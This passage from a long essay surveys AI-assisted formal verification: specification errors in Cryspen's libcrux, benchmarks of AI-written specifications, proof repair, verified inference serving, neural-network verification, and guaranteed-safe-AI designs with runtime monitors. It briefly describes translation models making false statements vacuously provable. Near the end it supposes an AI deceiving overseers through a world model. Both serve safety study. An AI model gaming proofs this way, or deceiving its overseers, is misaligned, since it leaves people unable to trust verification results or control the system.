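The specification added 1664 instead, which is the right constant for the reverse step. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gives 832. For *d* = 11, the two formulas differ on only about 31% of inputs, so Symbolic Software overstates the error when it lists five values of *d* and writes that the specification is wrong for every input at each of them. The specification also left out a conversion between two representations of a polynomial.

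The Rust code was correct in both places, so these errors did not harm users. The code and the specification gave different results, so no valid proof could have connected them, and anyone who tried to finish the proof would have discovered the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong function. The errors survived because Cryspen's build settings made F\* accept the proofs in the module linking the code to the specification without checking them.

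Symbolic Software also found a false lemma stating that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. F\* never checked the lemma because the default settings skip slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness. The failure was in the checker's setup, which people also have to trust.

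Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, gives the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan wrote the post before Symbolic Software published these three errors, so it does not address them. Bhargavan says that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, that parts of libcrux are not verified, and that the repository documents which ones. According to the post, every change must also pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip slow modules.

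Bhargavan adds that in nine years of use, developers twice found errors in the specifications of HACL\*, the library from Project Everest. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified C around it. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Cryspen's libraries. Of 13 vulnerabilities, nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but considers the two projects very different in how well they document what is proved and whether they run the proofs after each change. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to another part of the trusted base, hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust into F\*.

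If proofs took less labor, that would help with some of these failures, because a team could verify the archive code too and would have less reason to skip slow modules. But a proof would not catch a mistake about what people want if that mistake appears in both the specification and the code.

### Whether AI can write the specifications

Keles worries that there will soon be too many theorems for people to review. Researchers could trust the claims about seL4 and CompCert because other experts had examined the theorems and built on them, and because the people who spent years on the proofs had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. Keles would like people to stop using that phrase and instead say which properties they have proved.

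Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4 as a project that needed years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered. The labor figures support this only if the Haskell prototype counts as specification, which brings the specification work to 2.5 person-years, still less than a quarter of what the kernel proofs took. So specification was not the largest part of the work on seL4, but it could be in a similar project where agents write the proofs.

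AI may be able to write the specifications too, but how well it does so is hard to measure. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models from late 2025 and earlier to specify 164 short programming problems in Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that it allowed the correct results in a set of tests and could not prove that it allowed any of the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems. But when the researchers ran the tests for correct results on their own expert-written specifications, the best model could complete the proofs for only 30%. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

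*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) avoids this problem by running the tests instead of proving them. Each specification comes in two versions, one that states what a correct answer is and one that Lean can execute. A proof that the two versions agree on all valid inputs means that test results for the executable version also hold for the other. On 300 programming problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification 58% of the time on the first attempt and 81% of the time within four. A much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on such tests reached 66% and 84%.

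Here "acceptable" means that the specification passed the tests and other language models approved it. When two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications from their trained models, they found that 10 were wrong, all in how they defined a valid input. Proofs that the two versions agreed succeeded for 99.2% of accepted specifications, so they could have caught few of these errors, and they can't catch a misunderstanding that both versions share. At this error rate, a program with 50 separately specified functions would have about five wrong specifications. The rate comes from self-contained exercises with clear English descriptions.

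Using a model to review specifications helps only partly. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that compiled in Verus for 527 problems, and tests showed that 191 were wrong. When the same model judged the specifications, it approved 359, including 49 of the wrong ones, so about one in seven of its approvals was a mistake.

Existing code is a risky source for a specification because the code may have bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that received both a written requirement and a program. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes copied its mistake into the specification or wrote a specification too weak to expose the mistake. Better prompts did not fully solve this.

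Models can also make a false statement provable by changing what it means. *FaithformBench* (2026) includes the following incorrect step:

if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51.

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. All four specialized translation models in the study often corrected or hid errors like this. General-purpose models did this much less often.

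Another reply to the bottleneck argument is that many specifications already exist as tests, such as the fuzz targets that Anthropic and Theorem used, though theorems derived from them are only as strong as the tests.

Theorem also argues that one specification can cover a whole class of tasks. When a program is translated, optimized or reorganized, the result should behave like the original. People can define "behave like the original" once and let software generate the theorem for each program, as in *lf-lean*. The amount of human review then stays the same however many programs the agents handle.

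That one definition needs care, because a mistake in it affects every case. An early idea for *lf-lean* would have treated any two true statements as equivalent, so "True" would have been a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. Theorem therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond. The approach also preserves any bugs in the original and does not apply to a new program, which has no original to match.

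One reviewed specification can serve many proofs when correct behavior is already defined by an older program, a published standard or a general property such as never crashing. For new behavior, AI can write a good first draft of the specification, but its error rates are too high for critical software unless a person reads the draft.

### How long review takes

Few studies have measured how long it takes to write or review specifications. Experts took "several person-weeks" to write the 164 specifications in Yang, Li and colleagues' study and check one another's work. If that means three to six person-weeks, each specification took about 45 to 90 minutes, though most of the functions were only a few lines long. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students used an AI tool to specify and annotate small Dafny programs,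 such as one that finds the smallest number in an array, and took an average of 6.2 minutes per task. Their work was much easier to check, because the code came with tests that would pass only with a correct specification.

Reading seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification at one minute a line would take 82 hours. At the same rate, the 26,000 trusted lines in DeepMind's Signal project would take 433 hours, or about 11 working weeks, which is more than half of the 20 person-weeks the project reportedly took. Later projects could reuse the processor model without reviewing it again, though.

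Reviewers also have to notice what is missing from a specification. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) is a case study of AI-written banking software in which the author reviewed specifications instead of code. Once a specification was longer than a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped whole sections without saying so. Readers' opinions are also an unreliable check. In *SpecSyn* (2026), people who had studied a verification tool rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but it is easier to rate how well a specification seems to describe a program than to find the case it gets wrong.

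### Keeping proofs in step with changing code

For software that people use for many years, maintaining a proof can take more work than writing it. Suppose a proof takes 10 person-years to write and one person-year of repairs annually for 15 years, for a total of 25. If writing the proof took a hundredth of the work but repairs stayed the same, the total would be 15.1 person-years. If repairs also took a tenth of the work, the total would be 1.6.

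Small changes to a program often break its proofs. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote short Lean programs without changing what they do and checked whether the old proofs still worked. One type of rewrite moved code from a function *f* into a new helper function. A proof that relies on replacing *f* with its definition can then fail, because the definition now contains only a call to the helper. On tasks that had both human-written and model-written proofs, about 2% of the human-written proofs still worked after this type of rewrite, compared with 16% to 26% of those written by three specialized models.

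Most of the breaks were easy to fix. Changing a single name in the proof, for instance by telling Lean to expand the helper too, repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones. The programs were tiny, and the human proofs came from a benchmark whose developers had no reason to make them durable. Still, the number of broken proofs is a poor measure of the work needed to repair them.

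Agents can do some larger repairs without help. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents ACDC, which tests a compiler, fixes the defects it finds and updates the correctness proofs if a fix changes verified code. A well-chosen specification also reduces the number of repairs. In the banking case study, the code grew a great deal when the software gained scheduled payments, but the main invariant, that money is conserved, and its proof stayed the same.

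The changes to seL4 that took a lot of work were those that made an invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex helped with a change of this kind to CertiGC, a verified garbage collector. Garbage collectors find memory no longer in use and free it. CertiGC saves time by collecting newer objects separately from older ones. The original proof assumed that programs never change an object after creating it, so an old object could never point to a newer one. Wang wanted to support programs that do change objects, which requires the collector to keep a list of pointers from old objects to new ones. Otherwise, it might free a new object that an old one still needs.

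Codex proposed a new invariant, that every such pointer is on the list. Wang judged this the right condition, and Codex then carried it through the proof. Codex could add lemmas freely, but Wang had to approve any new definition and rejected extra assumptions that would have made the proof easier by weakening the theorem.

The repair took 12 days in April and May 2026. Codex was active for 59 hours, and Wang sent it 415 prompts, or about one for every nine minutes of activity. Repairing seL4's proof for the new reply permissions took about a person-year, but the two programs are very different. People had also worked on the new version of CertiGC on and off since November 2024, and Wang does not claim to have measured a speedup.

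Rocq accepted the main theorem on April 29. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption that no old object points to a newer one. The proof of the C code therefore did not apply to the programs the new version was meant to support. Removing the assumption and cleaning up the proof took three more days and 81 prompts, almost a fifth of the total.

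## Whether falling costs make it feasible to verify safety-critical AI systems

Cheaper proof writing helps a great deal with verifying ordinary software, but much less with verifying neural networks and the physical world. Suppose a company lets a neural network control the speed of a train. Its engineers might want to prove that the onboard computer runs the network correctly and that no intruder can alter its commands, which is a theorem about ordinary software. They might also want to prove that the network orders the brakes on whenever the signal is red. That theorem is about the network itself, a huge set of numbers produced by training, not written as code. A proof that the train never hits anything would also have to cover the brakes, the rails and the weather.

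### Ordinary software around a model

The operating systems, sandboxes, access controls and cryptography around a model are the same sorts of programs that people and agents have already verified, so the earlier cost figures apply to them. The main differences are in size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay written before the large AI proofs of late 2026, gives these figures:

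| Software | Purpose | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet | 149,000 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 |
| Linux | Operating-system kernel | About 40 million |
| Chrome | Web browser | About 50 million |

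*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk bet for funders. It considers anything over a million lines a high-risk bet that would need a drastic advance in AI. The reasoning starts from the quadratic relation found in the seL4 studies. If a project of *L* lines took *P* person-years and AI makes the work *s* times faster, a project of *n* lines takes

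*E* = (*P*/*s*)(*n*/*L*)²

person-years. The essay uses 10,000 lines and 20 person-years for seL4. For the largest effort anyone might fund, it takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that went into Linux. Solving for *n* gives about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speedup and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. (The essay rounds all three down.) Linux would take 128 million person-years without AI, even at the optimistic figure of eight person-years for seL4.

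The formula overestimates the labor for software that divides into parts. For the 158,000 lines of code in the Roissy airport shuttle, it gives about 5,000 person-years, far more than any rail project took. Siemens proved only safety properties, and the software was designed to make the proofs easy. For Milnes's 68,000 lines of textbook algorithms, the formula gives 925 person-years by hand, but with agents the work took 1,123 hours, or about 0.6 person-years. AI can't account for a more than thousandfold difference, so most of it probably comes from the algorithms being independent of one another.

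Where the quadratic relation holds, reducing proof effort helps large systems more than small ones, because specification effort grows only in proportion to the code. A system 20 times the size of seL4 would need about 10 person-years of specification and 4,400 of proof. If proof took a hundredth of the effort, the total would fall from 4,410 person-years to 54, a factor of about 80. The same change would reduce seL4's 11.5 person-years of specification and kernel proof by a factor of 19. Both calculations exclude effort spent on tools and assume that a hundredfold saving on small proofs carries over to large ones, which nobody has shown.

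At the end of 2026, the target of 200,000 lines looks too cautious for narrow properties, since Claude has already proved the absence of crashes in programs built from 123 libraries. For functional correctness of existing code, the target still looks ambitious. Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard covers part of one of the smaller programs on the essay's list. Many of the larger programs also run several threads at once, which the October theorems exclude. According to the essay, the multicore version of seL4 was still unverified. The two researchers who verified xv6 with AI agents used a logic for concurrent programs, but xv6 is far smaller than Linux.

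### Making the critical part small

A team that wants to confine an AI agent doesn't have to verify everything the agent runs on. KVM's 150,000 lines sit inside the Linux kernel, so a proof about KVM alone would have to assume that the other 40 million lines never corrupt its data. SeKVM's designers avoided this by moving the code that controls access to memory into a core of about 4,000 lines. The proof has to cover only this core because the rest of KVM and Linux, which still handles most functions, cannot read a virtual machine's data even if an attacker takes it over.

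Some evidence suggests that formally verified software can withstand real attackers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a program in which DARPA, the US defense research agency, put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by hired hackers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the same principle to the buildings where companies run their models. The design is meant to keep even the most capable foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It divides the system into separate zones, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and connects the zones with formally verified protocols. It also keeps each component minimal, so there is less to prove. Such a center is less convenient to use because it has limited connections to the outside and its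 operators can't freely change the software.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* also proposes verifying memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries first, including those in AI infrastructure. This is urgent because attackers have AI too. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and an attacker with such a model needs to find only one. But Galois, which sells verification, goes too far in calling a correctness proof the last patch a system needs. Most of the bugs in lean-zip and Cryspen's libraries were outside the proved code and still needed patches.

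Verified code also has to replace the code people use now. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol for secure web connections, came out of ten years of work but saw little use, according to the cyber resilience essay. Programs call it through different functions than OpenSSL's, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications. HACL\* met resistance at Firefox because the generated code didn't match the project's style. Proofs about existing code avoid both problems, but formal definitions of old languages are scarce. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has so many vendor dialects that one attempt to define it in the 1990s covered only 40% of the language, by its developers' account. Verifying compiled programs could avoid the need for a language definition, but someone would still have to find out what a decades-old program is supposed to do.

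### The software that runs the model

One piece of AI infrastructure has an unusually clear specification. In October 2026 or shortly before, Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, began Keystone, a project to build verified inference-serving software. This is the software that receives users' requests, runs a language model on them and returns the answers. At each step, the model calculates probabilities for the next token from its weights *W* and the tokens so far:

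*p* = *f*(*W*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *f* is a fixed mathematical function, so the specification can simply require the server to compute *f*. The proof is hard because of the optimizations that make the server fast. The server handles many users' requests in one batch, adding new ones as others finish, and stores intermediate results in small blocks scattered around memory. When two requests begin with the same text, it computes that part once and reuses the result, which is valid because the calculations for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Keystone requires a proof that the fast server refines the simple function, much as seL4's C code refines its specification.

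Such a theorem would also give privacy between users. If the server computes exactly *f*(*W*, *x*) for a user's text *x*, nobody else's text can affect the answer, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

Exactness is hard to achieve in practice because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger, so other users' requests can slightly change the result. Engineers must either fix the order, which slows the computation somewhat, or prove only that the error stays small, in which case privacy needs a separate proof. Timing also needs a separate proof, because if an answer arrives sooner when the server has already processed the same opening text, a user may be able to tell that somebody else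 sent it.

Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processors, in functions that thousands of threads execute at once. Donaldson's earlier tool GPUVerify tried to prove automatically that such functions have no data races, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one writes to it. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists newer efforts. The startup SF-Tensor is defining PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for graphics processors, in Lean so that people can prove these functions correct. The company Harmonic used its agent Aristotle to prove that a faster version of a C library for large numbers is equivalent to the original.

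Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the prospects for fully automatic tools, because a language model can't reduce the number of states a system can be in. The hope for Keystone is agents that write proofs, a task Donaldson thinks is more like programming than exhaustive search.

### Code that AI writes

AI systems also write large amounts of ordinary software. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks. New programs have no original to match, and people reviewing their specifications line by line cannot keep up with agents that write thousands of lines an hour.

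*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes a division of labor in which people write the specifications, AI agents write the proofs, Lean checks them, and people review the result for readability and speed. One example is a cryptographic library function that reduces a large number, stored in five 64-bit pieces, modulo a prime *p*. The specification requires the output to equal the input modulo *p* and sets limits on the output and on each piece. A mathematician can review this specification in a few minutes, but the code is so heavily optimized that its correctness is hard to see.

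The same slides, which Tegmark presented in April 2026, set out a plan to verify Signal's code in stages, starting with the protocols and the individual functions and later connecting the two. Seven months later, DeepMind announced that its agents had verified a compiled program built on that code. The projects have different goals, since Tegmark's collaborators want proofs that people can maintain, but DeepMind's announcement shows how quickly estimates of what is feasible for ordinary software can go out of date.

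### What people can prove about a neural network

A perfect proof of the serving software guarantees only that the computer runs the network as its weights specify. The verified server will still return a harmful answer if the weights produce one, so any theorem about the answers has to cover the network itself.

The property that researchers prove most often is robustness. Take an image *a* that the network labels correctly, and let ε be a small number. The theorem is that

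for every image *x* in which each pixel differs from *a* by at most ε, the network gives *x* the same label as *a*.

This rules out a known kind of attack, in which someone makes the network misread an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. But the theorem covers only one image, so proving it for 10,000 photographs of stop signs doesn't prove it for any other photograph.

Engineers can prove more about a neural network when its inputs have a clear physical meaning. In a slide presentation, Cofer (2023) describes a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. Using a tool called Marabou, Cofer and two colleagues proved that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. They also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Both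 results cover whole ranges of positions because the network's inputs include distance and direction, so a specification can refer to them directly.

Most of what people want from a language model has no formal specification. The model's inputs are tokens, and no one has a formula over tokens for "deceives the user" or "helps someone build a weapon". Robustness, the requirement that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged, doesn't carry over well either, because adding the single word "not" to a request should change the answer. An agent that writes proofs needs a statement to prove, and formulating one for these properties is a scientific problem that more labor may not solve.

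### Why exact checking takes so much computing

Many neural networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, then output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input makes such a network violate a given property is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

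The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃))

is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is true and 0 if all are false, so it computes "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃". Anyone can build a network with one such expression for each condition in the puzzle and add up the results. Asking whether the sum can reach the number of conditions is the same as asking whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all, a standard NP-complete problem. (Real inputs can also be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added units that force them close to 0 or 1.)

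Verification is difficult because each unit outputs max(0, *z*), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output *z*. If a checker knows which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Reluplex verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations, by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

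Faster tools calculate bounds instead of exact values. Suppose two units both compute max(0, *x*) and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a simple method bounds each unit's output between 0 and 1. It then bounds the difference between −1 and 1, because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same *x*. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows these bounds to −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow them more. With thousands of inputs, there are far too many ways to split to try them all, so the tools need good rules for choosing where to split.

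The best of these tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can prove robustness for some image networks with millions of weights, usually for very small ε. The largest language models have at least tens of thousands of times as many weights, and their internal operations are harder to bound than max(0, *z*).

Cheaper computing does little to offset exponential growth in the work of verifying a neural network. In the worst case, each extra unit doubles the work, so computing that is a thousand times cheaper pays for only about ten more units. Real networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case, which is why people have been able to verify some with millions of weights. Even so, exponential growth is a very different obstacle from the one that slowed seL4, whose team knew how to do the proof but needed years to write it.

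### Shorter proofs of what a network does

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Understanding the algorithm might make it possible to prove things about the network while checking fewer cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Gross and Agrawal later turned to ordinary software, and Anthropic credits both as co-authors on its October 2026 article.

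The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "the network is right on at least 95% of inputs". In the main version of the task, the network reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One way to prove a bound is to run the network on every input, which a computer can finish and which gives the exact accuracy. But a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, reading a text of 1,000 tokens, would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

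The shorter proofs used knowledge of how the network solves the task. Roughly, the network attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can check these two behaviors separately, for each number or pair of numbers, without running through most of the full inputs. It has to use the worst case for whatever it doesn't check, so its lower bound on accuracy is below the true accuracy.

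Gross and colleagues devised 102 such proof strategies and compared the computation each needed with the bound it gave. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave better bounds. Understanding a network therefore shortens proofs about it, at least for networks this small.

They also found that even a good explanation of a network leaves small discrepancies that look like noise, and that these become a bigger problem as networks grow. Suppose 100 parts of a network each deviate from the explanation by up to 0.01. If the deviations are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. But unless researchers can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. A large model has vastly more parts. Agents could do much of the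 work of finding explanations and try far more strategies than people did. That would save labor, but the noise would remain unless researchers learned to explain it or to train networks with less of it.

### Whole AI systems acting in the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) have a more ambitious plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want proofs about the effects of an AI system on the world, which require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything around it. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. Ammann, a coauthor who now directs a British research program based on these ideas, gives one form the specification can take:

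P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε

The proof doesn't have to look inside a neural network. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which engineers certify as a unit. For the train in the opening example, let *v* be its speed, *d* the distance to the nearest obstacle and *b* the deceleration when the brakes are fully on. The train needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the monitor maintains the invariant

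*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

Before passing on a command from the network, the monitor checks whether the invariant would still hold a moment later. If it would not, the backup controller brakes. Under full braking, each meter traveled reduces both sides of the invariant by one, so it holds until the train stops. The train therefore stops in time whatever commands the network issues. The monitor is a few lines of ordinary code, and agents could probably verify it today at very little cost.

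Some systems have no backup like a brake. When a neural network helps run a power grid, engineers may have to prove that the network itself keeps the grid stable, and Ammann concedes that a direct proof may be infeasible. One alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the grid a number that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If such a function exists, the grid must settle into the desired state. For a system that halves its error *e* at each step, *e*² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. No person could write such a function for a grid, but a second neural network can learn one, and a checker then only has to confirm that it has the required properties. This is usually much easier than finding the function, but it still means verifying a neural network, so the size limits described above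 apply.

### The objection that no proof covers the physical world

The train theorem depends on the braking deceleration *b*. At 20 meters per second with *b* = 1 m/s², the train needs 200 meters to stop. If ice halves the real deceleration, it needs 400. A train that starts braking 250 meters from an obstacle will then hit it at about 12 meters per second. The proof will still be valid, because it assumes the train brakes at 1 m/s².

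Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model, but not that a model of the physical world is right. Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the methods structural engineers use to model the forces on a bridge. Those methods are very useful, but engineers treat the results as estimates and allow a margin for error. On this view, guaranteed safe AI would also produce estimates, however rigorous its mathematics.

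Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their world models are supposed to include uncertainty about which probabilities are correct, so the proof has to hold for a whole set of models. The train's engineers could prove the theorem for every *b* from 0.5 to 1.2 and start braking at 400 meters. The proof would then cover ice, but not wet leaves that reduce *b* to 0.3, because the train would need 667 meters to stop. A wider range would cover more conditions but make the train slower, and a proof checker can't choose the range because that requires judgment about rails and weather. Ammann would also have the system compare its observations with the model while it runs. This would reveal the leaves in time for the next train, though perhaps too late for the first.

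I think Dickson's objection is logically correct, but it matters less for trains than for an AI system that advises millions of people. seL4's proof also rests on a hardware model that could be wrong, and people still have good reason to trust the kernel. Engineers have measured brakes for more than a century and know roughly how badly they can fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how people respond to advice, or a definition of harm that would cover their responses.

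A regulator who receives a proof also needs to know that it is about the system in use. A digital fingerprint of the program confirms this for software. Ammann's document lists how to confirm it for a machine among the questions that still need research, and somebody would presumably have to inspect the machine.

### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

Another objection is that writing a world model in mathematics looks like a mistake AI researchers have made before. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, observed that researchers in chess, speech recognition and computer vision spent years building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that learned from data with more computing power outperformed those programs. On this view, learned systems would handle the real world better, and companies would deploy those instead.

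Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that people no longer have to build the models by hand. If agents can write 180 million lines of proof, they might also write detailed models of a power grid and revise them as data comes in. Learning and computing power would then supply the models' structure too, and people and checkers could inspect it because it would be written as mathematics.

The reply is fairly strong for proofs, where a checker catches mistakes, but weaker for models. Claude's model of etcd did not match the code, even though etcd's source is public. A grid has no source code to compare a model with, only measurements. Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, but leaves open how much AI can help, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers could do it much more easily in a world model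 than in a proof.

### What became of ARIA's program

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, the program Ammann directs at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The program's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a specification before allowing it to take effect.

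The plan included £18 million for a nonprofit that would develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that part as canceled. Ammann gives two reasons for the change. Frontier models improved faster than ARIA had expected, so it moved the money from training models to building tools for them. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program turned to making society more resilient.

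The tools ARIA wants are still ambitious. They include a common mathematical language for programs, physical processes and neural networks, and a database that accepts a statement only with its proof, so that many agents can work in parallel. Ammann calls the common language a bet. People are designing it in advance on the basis of category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, so the bitter lesson may yet apply, which is that general methods using more computation tend to outperform methods built on human knowledge.

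The applications now begin with cybersecurity, which means ordinary software. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million in total for three to six teams, roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams are to build security-critical components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main properties. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, they work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. Keystone is one of the funded projects, and applicants in the autumn round were due to hear on November 30, 2026. Energy grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve, but the program ends in 2027.
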